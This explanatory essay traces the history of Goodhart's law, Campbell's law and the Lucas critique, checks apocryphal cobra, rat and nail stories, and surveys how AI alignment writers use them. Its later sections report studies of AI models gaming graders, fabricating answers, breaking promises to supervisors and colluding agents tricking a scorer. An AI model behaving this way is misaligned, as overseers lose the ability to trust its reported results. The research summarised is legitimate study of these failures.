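Campbell has a much better claim than Goodhart to being the first to write that a measure loses its value when it becomes a goal, but he was not the first to notice the problem. He cites a 1967 article by Etzioni and Lehman for his point about record keeping, and a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of measuring performance. No one has shown that Goodhart took the idea from Campbell. Campbell was writing about officials who distort their own figures, a subject that already had researchers. Seidman and Couzens, for example, quote his 1969 warning in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, their study of political pressure on American crime statistics.

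### Where the two statements differ

Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two things, such as interest rates and money, that people have observed in past data and then try to use for control. The standard wording is about a single measure that people turn into a target, and it applies even without past data.

The relationship between inflation and unemployment fits Goodhart's sentence but not the standard wording. In the data of the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might therefore allow more inflation to create jobs. Once workers and employers expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment goes back up. The pattern has collapsed under pressure for control, but the inflation and unemployment rates are still as good at measuring inflation and unemployment as they were before.

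One of Campbell's police examples fits only the standard wording. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Suppose people report 100 burglaries and officers solve 30, a rate of 30 per cent. If the officers leave 40 unsolved complaints out of the records, the rate rises to 50 per cent (30 out of 60). The measure has become worse because it is a target. However, Campbell notes that there was no independent record of the complaints, so nobody had observed a regularity between recorded and real complaints that could then collapse.

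M3 fits the standard wording only loosely. Statisticians went on counting bank deposits correctly, and M3 failed only as a guide to spending in the economy. Similarly, a clerk running the Hanoi rat bounty could count the tails correctly while the rats were still alive, which is a different problem from miscounting the tails.

The standard wording, Strathern's, also allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart wrote only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse. Louisiana has had a target for nutria tails since 2002, and nobody has shown that the tail count stopped being a fair guide to how many animals were killed. Campbell thought the American cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to distortion, even though people used it for decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

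Many people who quote Goodhart's law are thinking of cheating and pressure at work. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a note on a software developer's website, suggests that people in the technology industry usually mean Campbell's law, though it still attributes the standard wording to Goodhart. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply the name more broadly, to any case in which people push a metric until further effort is useless or harmful, and sort these cases into four kinds.

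### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published a more rigorous version of Goodhart's point, known as the Lucas critique. Governments used equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that such equations partly reflect how people behaved under the old policy, so they will no longer apply when a new policy changes that behaviour. The classic example is the link between inflation and unemployment.

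The critique explains the invented equation for money well. People's underlying behaviour was the same in all four rows of the table, but the shorter equation held only while the cartel fixed the spread. An economist who understood why people held money would have known that abolishing the cartel would matter.

This is harder to do at a central bank than in an example. Hacche tried to repair his equation for M3 by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for large deposits. The high-street banks had begun issuing them in their own names after the reform. The added rate had a clear effect, and the equation explained M3 better. But the other numbers in the equation changed too, and Hacche concluded that the addition could not fully account for the earlier errors.

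In the blog post *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, the economist Scott Sumner calls Goodhart's law "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique". This is doubtful because Goodhart spoke in Sydney the year before Lucas's paper came out. Goodhart agrees that the two share a core idea. In his encyclopedia entry, he writes that, unlike Lucas, he had no "deeper underlying analysis", only some limited observation.

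He does think his law covers more than Lucas's argument, which is only about how the public responds to a policy. The authorities who set a target also want to be able to say they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. The leaders of Cheliabinsk did this when they accepted apartment blocks without roofs.

Goodhart describes the law in the same entry as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says he never expected people to use it regularly, let alone seriously. He credits Strathern with the restatement. In an interview reported in the Radix UK article, he said he was "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Goodhart (2025) wrote the two-page entry on the law in the second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*.

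## How AI alignment writers tell these stories

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have adopted Goodhart's law and the stories about cobras, rats and nails. Several warn readers that a story is doubtful, but others use one as evidence.

The examples below come from searches of the web and of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for the names of the stories together with "alignment", "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". These searches miss writers who explain the same problem without the stories, so the examples are not a representative sample and can't show how common the stories are.

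### Cobras and rats

Dan Hendrycks, director of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tells the Delhi story in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He calls it an anecdote and pairs it with another, about a dog that got a steak for saving children from a river and turned out to be pushing them in.

Hendrycks draws two lessons from the cobra story. The first is that people may find a way to collect a reward without producing the result. The second is that when the bounty ended and the number of cobras supposedly rose, this "shows how designers can be forced" either to keep a scheme that isn't working or to risk making things worse. The story can't show this, because the dilemma depends on the release of the snakes, which nobody has documented. Even within the story, the governor could have bought the last captive cobras before he ended the bounty.

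Three months later Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used the Hanoi rats instead, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They cite a source and write only that residents cut off the tails and spared the rats "perhaps" to increase the future supply. They don't claim that Hanoi ended up with more rats. They use the story to show that people can do very well on a proxy measure while missing the goal. The reports of tailless rats support that, although the paper's phrase "completely failing" is too strong when nobody knows how many of the rats died. The paper also gives AI examples, including a program that played a boat-racing game and learned to crash into other boats and set its own on fire instead of circling the track.

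*AI Safety II*, a 2025 blog post from Synthesis AI, recommends the same substitution. It tells the cobra story, then says that the story seems to be an exaggeration and that others "certainly happened and have been well documented, so why not give those instead?" Its replacement is the story of Hanoi, which was soon "full of tailless rats". That is also an exaggeration, since in Vann's own essay an official reported seeing one such rat. Even a sceptic finds it hard to leave out the cobra story, because a category is named after it. A few paragraphs later, the post uses the story to illustrate the "cobra effect", one of the types of Goodhart's law it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant.

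The same author complains that even a Google DeepMind course mentions the cobras, "albeit in the form of a fable". Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah announced the 75-minute course in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (2025). If the course does present the story as a fable, students have fair warning that it may not be history.

### The nail factory

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, uses the Soviet nail factory story to argue that more capable AI systems are more dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes designers who want one thing, A, but train a system to pursue an approximation, B. Improving B also improves A at first, but past a certain point A gets worse as B keeps improving. A more capable system can push B further, so it is more likely to pass that point.

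Their example is the longer version of the nail factory story, which has tiny nails as well as huge ones. They call the story "apocryphal", which is enough to warn readers, and give no source for it. They cite Goodhart's 1984 book for Goodhart's law, but the sentence they put in quotation marks is a variant of Strathern's.

The nail factory story doesn't fit Bengio and colleagues' argument very well. The factory goes wrong as soon as it gets a target, with no early period when pursuing the target produces better nails, and it never becomes more capable. The paper has a better comparison elsewhere. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown grizzly can just take the fish. This is openly an analogy, and it includes the increase in strength that the nail story lacks.

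### An argument on LessWrong

The nail story was already familiar to readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI alignment since its early days. On 13 March 2010 a user called blogospheroid wrote in *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, a post on the forum, that Soviet nail factories, with both the tiny and the giant nails, "should be" the law's most famous examples.

The post gave no source for the nail story. Its author said that the number and weight of nails had both been good guides to output before central planning, which makes the story fit Goodhart's idea of a regularity that collapses under pressure. The author also suggested that people laugh at such stories because their own societies are much better run than the Soviet Union was.

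A commenter called taw objected that, judged by results, the Soviet Union had done about as well as other countries. A long argument followed about Soviet gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Another commenter, James_K, used the nail from the cartoon as evidence, arguing that communist countries inflated their GDP by making "large quantities of worthless goods (like gigantic nails)".

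Douglas_Knight replied that people who laugh at these stories reinforce "basically false beliefs about Soviet efficiency". He or she mentioned tiny nails instead of gigantic ones: "The stories about tiny nails are true, but they are not representative." Another user, beoShaffer, asked for a source, because everything they could find suggested that the story was a joke.

Douglas_Knight agreed about the giant nail, which had appeared as a joke in Krokodil in about 1960, but said the tiny nails were close to anecdotes that were probably not jokes. Douglas_Knight had only heard these anecdotes and couldn't cite them, so instead offered two passages from the economist Alec Nove, the ones about heavy steel, glass and paper, useless lorry journeys, and Khrushchev's chandeliers and sofas. beoShaffer answered, "Ok, that makes sense," and Douglas_Knight posted the cartoon's caption in Russian.

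This discussed the evidence better than most printed versions of the story do, but the evidence supports the story of the giant nail, not the one about small nails. Nove's steel, glass and paper were too heavy, and the giant nail is an exaggerated example of the same fault. None of his examples concerns a factory that made things too small in order to make more of them. The earliest known source in print for the small nails is still Newsweek's unsourced paragraph about Kuibyshev.

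The correction changed only what Douglas_Knight wrote, and the post still presents both kinds of nail as fact. Its author relies on them again near the end, arguing that nobody would try "anything as weird as the large nails" where managers used their own judgment. Other writers on the forum have linked to the post many times, including in a suggested reading order from 2011. Anyone who follows those links sees the claim at once but has to search 123 comments to find the correction.

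LessWrong's reference entry, *Goodhart's law*, now tells the story with shoes. A Soviet factory judged on how many shoes it makes produces more and more tiny ones, which are useless although "the numbers look good". The entry gives no source. The nearest parallel is Kelleher's shoe factory, but it made boys' shoes that people could wear.

An earlier version of the entry *Goodhart's law* introduced the Soviet story with the word "consider". According to the edit history, an editor changed this to say that one form of the law "is demonstrated by" the story. The new wording presents an invented factory as evidence for the law, when it can only serve as an illustration.

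### The standard wording

Writers about AI also repeat the usual mistake of crediting Charles Goodhart with the law's most famous sentence, which Strathern published in 1997. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper about reward models (programs that score an AI system's answers in place of human judges), attributes the sentence to him when warning that training a system too hard against such a model can make the system worse. Synthesis AI's author dates the sentence to 1975. In April 2026, tianpan.co's *Goodhart's Law Is Now an AI Agent Problem* called it "over 40 years old", when it was 29.

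Some alignment writers quote Goodhart correctly. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) quotes his original sentence, cites his 1984 book, and then gives the popular form as a "more accessible expression", citing Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant quote Goodhart's original in a footnote.

Crediting the sentence to the wrong person does little harm to an argument about reward models, but treating the sentence as a law of nature matters more. Educative's *The Alignment Problem*, a page from a commercial course, tells the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. It says the "root cause" of such mistakes is Goodhart's law. But the law only describes what tends to happen to measures that become targets, and doesn't explain why Midas made a careless wish.

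In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed bases a forecast on the standard wording of Goodhart's law. He argues that an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks, the usual tests of AI ability, would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over to the world outside the laboratory. He concludes that automating AI research will not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields. The essay includes a warning about "bombastic claims", and Reed may be right for other reasons. But the standard wording alone can't support his forecast, because it doesn't specify how far a measure can rise before it stops being useful.

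El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more useful answer in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They open with the standard wording and then work out when it is true. Their basic model is

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ is the error, the part of the measure that has nothing to do with the goal. The result depends on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal bell curve centered on zero, with the same spread. On average, an option's true value is then half its score, so an option that scores 4 is worth about 2 and one that scores 6 is worth about 3. The measure overstates the value of high-scoring options, but choosing a higher score still gets a better result on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

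Suppose that enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous successes. A score of 3 may still reflect something good, but a score of 100 is almost certainly an ordinary option with a huge error. Among the highest scores, G therefore tends to fall as M rises, so choosing the top score is worse than choosing a merely good one. This is the strong form, the only one in which pushing the measure to its limit defeats the purpose.

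They also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has recently seen. The program's designers underestimate the size of this shift. According to Synthesis AI, most settings that do well on the designers' measure also serve the user well, but one wrong number in the model is enough to make the highest-scoring settings serve the user extremely badly.

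The history of Goodhart's law has also become training material for AI. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to use invented documents to keep a model from misbehaving more widely after it learns reward hacking. One of the documents, "The Long Prehistory of Specification Gaming", begins with "a British economist and some city hospitals". It explains Goodhart's 1975 observation through inflation and unemployment, not interest rates and money. It also credits a turning point in AI safety to a Berkeley researcher called Elena Vasquez, who appears to be fictional.

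### Eleven texts compared

| Text | Date | Story or wording | Point it serves | Source given? | Doubt expressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* | July 2018 | Both wordings of the law | Pursuing a measure of human values leads away from the values | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | March 2023 | Cobras | A bad incentive can be hard to withdraw | Apparently not | Only the word "anecdote" |
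| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | June 2023 | Rats | AI can meet a proxy goal and miss the real one | Yes | About the motive |
| *Elephant in the Room* | September 2024 | Standard wording | Training too hard against a reward model does harm | Goodhart's name only | No |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* | October 2024 | Standard wording | Pursuing a measure backfires under some conditions | Apparently not | Yes, they test it |
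| Bengio and colleagues | February 2025 | Nails and a variant wording | More capable AI is riskier | For the law only | Yes, "apocryphal" |
| Krakovna and Shah, *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* | February 2025 | Cobras, according to Synthesis AI | Teaching AI safety | None reported | Told as a fable |
| Synthesis AI | 2025 | Cobras, rats and standard wording | Introducing Goodhart's law | Not for the stories | About the cobras |
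| tianpan.co | April 2026 | Standard wording | Coding models learn to pass tests, not to code better | Apparently not | No |
| Reed | May 2026 | Standard wording | Automated research won't quickly bring superintelligence | Apparently not | Only a general warning |
| LessWrong, *Goodhart's law* | July 2026 | Tiny shoes | A powerful AI would break any proxy for human values | No | No |

Six of these texts tell a story about cobras, rats, nails or shoes, but only the one by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside clearly gives a source for it. Bengio and colleagues say that the nail story is apocryphal but not where it came from, so readers don't learn that the giant nail came from a cartoon.

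### Writers who use documented cases

Writers can illustrate perverse incentives with human examples that aren't doubtful. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses American teachers who neglected whatever the standardised tests left out, and cites a source. Krakovna and colleagues use the story of King Midas in their DeepMind post on specification gaming, and they call it a myth.

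Krakovna wrote a quiz about real AI systems for the DeepMind course. The *AGI safety course workbook* gives a source for each of the quiz's four cases, including a 2018 bug report for the flipped Lego block. In another case, a program playing the video game Qbert learns to lure an enemy off a cliff, which earns it enough points for an extra life, so it can repeat the trick indefinitely. Students must decide whether each case is specification gaming or another kind of failure, or answer that there isn't enough information to tell.

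*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains reward hacking entirely through AI cases, with footnotes. In one case, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

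Rogero also reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models tests they can pass only by cheating, found the same except for Anthropic's Claude models. A third group found less cheating among more capable models.

Legal scholars have also borrowed from AI writers. *The governance misspecification problem* applies the AI idea of a badly specified objective to human laws, and one of its cases is a Soviet loophole that is much better documented than the nail factory story. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down on their targets before completing a circle, so they would never legally be in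 orbit. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered these missiles.

Comparisons with people can also suggest experiments. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories of crime to predict when AI models will cheat. It presents them as sources of hypotheses to test, "not as claims that machines are offenders".

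## What the stories can and cannot show about AI systems

A story about rats can help explain an AI failure if the scheme in the story failed in the same way. Breeding cobras, cutting the tails off live rats and making nails too heavy are different responses to a bad measure, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Writers still often use the three stories interchangeably.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

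Some chemical plants made extra waste gas to earn carbon credits for destroying it, much as Indian villagers are said to have bred cobras for the bounty. In 1998 a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle did something similar. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about a doubtful AI anecdote that also collects real failures, the program's designers rewarded it for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

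For example, suppose the program earns a point for every metre it gains on a goal 100 metres away. Riding straight there earns 100 points. A loop that takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back earns 20 points a lap, so after six laps the program has 120 points and is no nearer the goal. The designers can fix this by deducting a point for every metre it moves away from the goal, so that a lap earns nothing. Charging the chemical plants for the gas they made would have worked the same way.

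That remedy would not have helped in Hanoi, where a catcher could produce the proof of a kill without killing the rat. A similar problem arose with a simulated robot arm whose reward came from a second program, which had learned to predict how people would judge the arm's performance. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, so that it only appeared to have reached the target. Designers facing this problem need better evidence, such as the view from a second camera. Better evidence usually takes more work to collect, as Hanoi's officials found when they collected whole rats.

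Soviet steel mills reported the weight of their sheets accurately, but planners had not measured whether customers wanted sheets that thick. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s, selected them for speed and warned that they could reach high speeds simply by falling over. That speed was also real, so a second camera would only confirm it. The designer has to reward something else as well, such as the distance a creature covers.

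In Goodhart's case of 1975, the link between interest rates and money broke after the Bank of England changed the rules for banks, although nobody was trying to raise the number. AI benchmarks can fail in a similar way. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to detect. That correlation weakens when developers train a model on public data that includes the test questions, report results selectively or tune the model to please its raters. Training on the test questions can happen by accident, since anyone who copies a large part of the web may copy them too. Some correlation may remain, and researchers can check how much by testing the model on new questions.

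### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures by their cause. They imagine a regulator, which could be a government or someone training an AI system, who has a goal but can see only a measure of it. The regulator accepts only options that score above some threshold on that measure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection makes the relationship between the measure and the goal collapse. They describe four types of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

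In the **regressional** type, the measure is inexact, so choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest type to beat, because a coach can use statistics to lower his expectations. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. These views are compatible, because a coach with realistic expectations still misses the excellent short players.

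In the **extremal** case, the measure works over the usual range and fails outside it. Suppose the value of an AI system's answer is 10L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. An answer of 100 words is worth 9, and one of 200 words is worth 16. A designer who has seen only these two will conclude that longer is better, and a straight line through the two points predicts a value of 58 for 800 words. The true value is 16, the same as for 200 words, and an answer of 1,000 words is worth nothing.

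Researchers disagree about how often AI systems will reach such extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the harmful form of Goodhart's law "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because any measure of complicated human preferences leaves things out, and errors can grow in any of the things it omits. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* showed that whether optimizing for a measure does harm depends on how common enormous errors are compared with enormous successes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* accepts that nobody can know this in advance, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence that enormous errors are common.

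In a **causal** failure, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Answer length can fail as a measure in this way too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of programs that score AI answers in place of people, supposes that informative answers tend to be both long and good. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Extra length never helps here because it was only a sign that an answer was informative, whereas in the extremal example it helps up to a point.

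In **adversarial** cases, someone with different goals causes the collapse, which can happen without any reward from the regulator. If a hospital always buys the scanner that does best on one test image, a manufacturer can tune its scanner to that image. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind "Campbell's law" and the kind that involves an incentive a "cobra effect".

Researchers still cite the scheme. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), for example, uses it in an argument about how metrics distort science.

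### "Cobra effect" as a technical term

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an incentive adds the regulator's measure to whatever the agent already wanted:

aim under the incentive = original aim + M

In a "normal" cobra effect, the agent finds another cause of the metric M, which the regulator had overlooked or had assumed would stay constant, and increases it. Officials who pay for dead cobras assume that the cobras come from the wild. Breeding is another source, but it was too small to matter before the bounty. In a "non-causal" cobra effect, the agent favours the options that score best on M without adding a new cause, which makes a regressional or extremal effect worse.

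Manheim and Garrabrant call the events in India "supposed", and their model does not depend on them. Their definition is broader than Siebert's because it does not require the original problem to get worse, although their summary of the story ends with more cobras than before. Nobody has documented that Hanoi ended up with more rats than before, but cutting tails off live rats is a normal cobra effect in their sense either way.

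They do not discuss rats, nails or waste gas themselves, but their definitions suggest these places for the cases:

| Case | What broke the link between measure and goal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cobra breeding, as alleged | Breeding as a new source of dead snakes | Normal cobra effect |
| HFC-23 credits | Extra production of the gas | Normal cobra effect |
| Hanoi rat tails | Tails from living rats | Normal cobra effect |
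| Soviet sheet steel | Mills' preference for thick sheet | Non-causal cobra effect |
| The giant nail, in the cartoon | A weight far outside the useful range | Non-causal cobra effect, with an extremal failure |
| British money after 1971 | The Bank of England's own reform | Causal |
| Fort Benning pigs | Bait that fed the pigs it was meant to attract | Causal |
| Louisiana nutria | Many tails from places without damage | Regressional at most |

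Some of these classifications are debatable. Goodhart's case is also partly regressional if the measures that central banks chose had good records partly because of luck.

### Programs without motives

The bicycle program is harder to classify. It behaved much like the chemical plants, but a plant manager wanted profit before anyone offered carbon credits, while the program began with no preferences at all. The incentive therefore had no original aim to modify.

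The program learned by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. It tries different actions, and the training procedure makes those that earn more reward more likely in future. The program doesn't need to know that a reward exists or what its designers hoped for. A rat-catcher in Hanoi had to think of cutting off a tail and letting the rat go, but training can find a trick without anyone thinking of it. Some early simulated walking machines evolved to exploit a tiny rounding error in the computer's arithmetic that their programmers had not known about.

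This difference limits what the human stories can predict. People in Bangalore brought in far fewer snakes when Nicholson cut the reward, because they were hunting for the money. An AI model under test usually receives no reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an AI evaluation organisation, explains that a model's cheating on such tests is evidence of what it learned in training. Removing the reward may therefore not stop a model from cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes tests in which nearly every model tried to recover the answers to hard programming problems, although the test environment did not contain them. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" and not a sign of intelligence.

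People also have scruples, or at least worry about getting caught. METR pays human testers more for higher scores on the tasks it gives to AI models, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. Humans have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally caught them doing so. Still, these testers don't fit very well with the usual moral of the cobra story, that anyone would exploit such a bounty.

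### Models that reason about the grader

The contrast between scheming people and mindless programs was more accurate a few years ago. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure, but it said that later models might be.

METR points out that a program playing a boat-racing game could not have known what a race was for, whereas recent language models can describe what their users want. In one test, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program but planned instead to find the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

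That shows o3 could recognise the cheating when asked, but not that it cheated because it wanted a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate that motive from the ability to recognise cheating. The researchers took versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was taught that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a programming task.

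| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, and in this respect it resembled a snake hunter who responds to the price. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have given similar figures in both columns.

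The experiment did not test the versions of o3 that the public used. On harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in a program, the late version also followed the grader more than the early one did, but the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or pursues it to protect some other objective. Their results therefore can't show whether the model had anything like the rat-catcher's reasons for wanting the money.

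If cheating were a reflex, more reasoning might give a model a chance to reconsider and cheat less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six cheated more at the high setting, though in three of them the difference could have been due to chance. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at either setting, which looks more like a reflex. Cheating may be a reflex in some models and tasks but not in others.

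*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation found that the agents had worked together for days to trick the program that scored them.

### What training and rules change

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. One closely resembles the Hanoi tails. The model must complete several written tasks and save its answers, but the file for one task is empty. The model has learned that a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article was missing, read the checking program and wrote a summary of the article anyway. In another setting, a model that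 is short of its sales quota can record a sale that doesn't count, the kind of entry Soviet managers called an add-on.

To find out whether training was responsible, they compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was made by giving the first further training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed the specification more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170 per cent would turn 10 cases in 100 into 27. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved programming. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

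*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easier to recognise by altering the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A problem might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to say that 7 is not prime. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. With one altered test per problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the problems that involved repairing large pieces of real software, but only 2.9 per cent of a set of short puzzles.

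GPT-5's cheating rate on puzzles with contradictory tests fell from 92 to 1 per cent when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Their looser instructions did not cover what to do if a test contradicted the description, so some of the 92 per cent may have reflected confusion about which to follow. On the software repairs, giving the models a way to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, though the models then did worse on the ordinary, solvable problems.

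Telling o3 not to cheat, however, made almost no difference on one METR task. In the setting with the empty file, permission to skip an impossible task brought fabrication below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7 per cent. An honest way out seems to help more reliably than a prohibition, although the evidence comes from a few models and tasks. The human stories include no such option, as a Soviet manager who could not meet his plan had no comparable way to ask for a more sensible one.

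### Does it matter if a story is false?

In one AI legend, Army researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. It works perfectly until someone realises that it has learned to recognise the weather, because the photographers took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces this story to a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a program might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. People repeated his suggestion as fact and added details, much as they turned a rumour about snake breeding into an event in Delhi.

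The essay argues that people should stop telling the tank story. The story gives students no idea how common or serious the problem is, and it is useless to researchers who need real failures to test their diagnostic tools. It may also make people complacent by suggesting that AI fails in obvious and rather funny ways. The nail cartoon carries the same risk. Anyone can see what is wrong with a nail the size of a factory, but the invented accuracy figures that Thaman caught had passed every automatic check.

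People can still understand a mechanism from an invented case. Nobody needs to find the hospital with the scanner to see how a manufacturer could exploit its test. The tank legend also describes a mistake that researchers do make. Thomas Dietterich's group trained a program to identify 54 kinds of insect from photographs of specimens in alcohol. Students had photographed one kind at a time, and because the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, the program learned to recognise the bubbles. Dietterich called it "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He evidently knew the legend, which had not prevented the mistake but made it easy to name afterwards.

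An invented case is weaker evidence when the argument depends on what people would do, because its author decides what they do. The cobra story depends on people breeding cobras in captivity and then releasing them. It shows that a bounty could backfire if people did both, but it doesn't show whether they would do so.

A reader who learns that the Delhi events are undocumented may also start to doubt the argument they illustrated, even if the argument is sound. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and a writer who presents the story as a fable from the start runs little risk of it. But a doubtful example can distract readers, as the Soviet nail story did on LessWrong.

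### The schemes that nobody retells

Even a true story is only one case. The HFC-23 credits show that people sometimes produce a harm to collect money for removing it, but not how often this happens. Finding that out would require a count of all the schemes in which it could have happened.

The stories people repeat are a poor substitute for that count, because a bounty that works makes a dull story and is less likely to be retold. Louisiana's successful nutria payments, for example, are much less famous than Delhi's cobras. Suppose that 10 out of 100 bounty schemes backfire, and writers retell five of the failures but only one of the 90 successes. Someone who reads all six accounts will see a failure rate of 83 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Checking that each story is accurate would not correct this, since all six could be true.

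Collections of AI failures have the same bias. The circling bicycle and the deceptive robot arm come from a list of rewards that went wrong, and nobody keeps a matching list of rewards that worked as intended.

AI researchers have an advantage over historians because they can run the same test hundreds of times and count the honest attempts as well. The rates they find still depend on the choice of tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built their settings to make cheating possible, and Gui found the most attempts to cheat on the hardest problems. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and about 30 per cent on another, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the second set.
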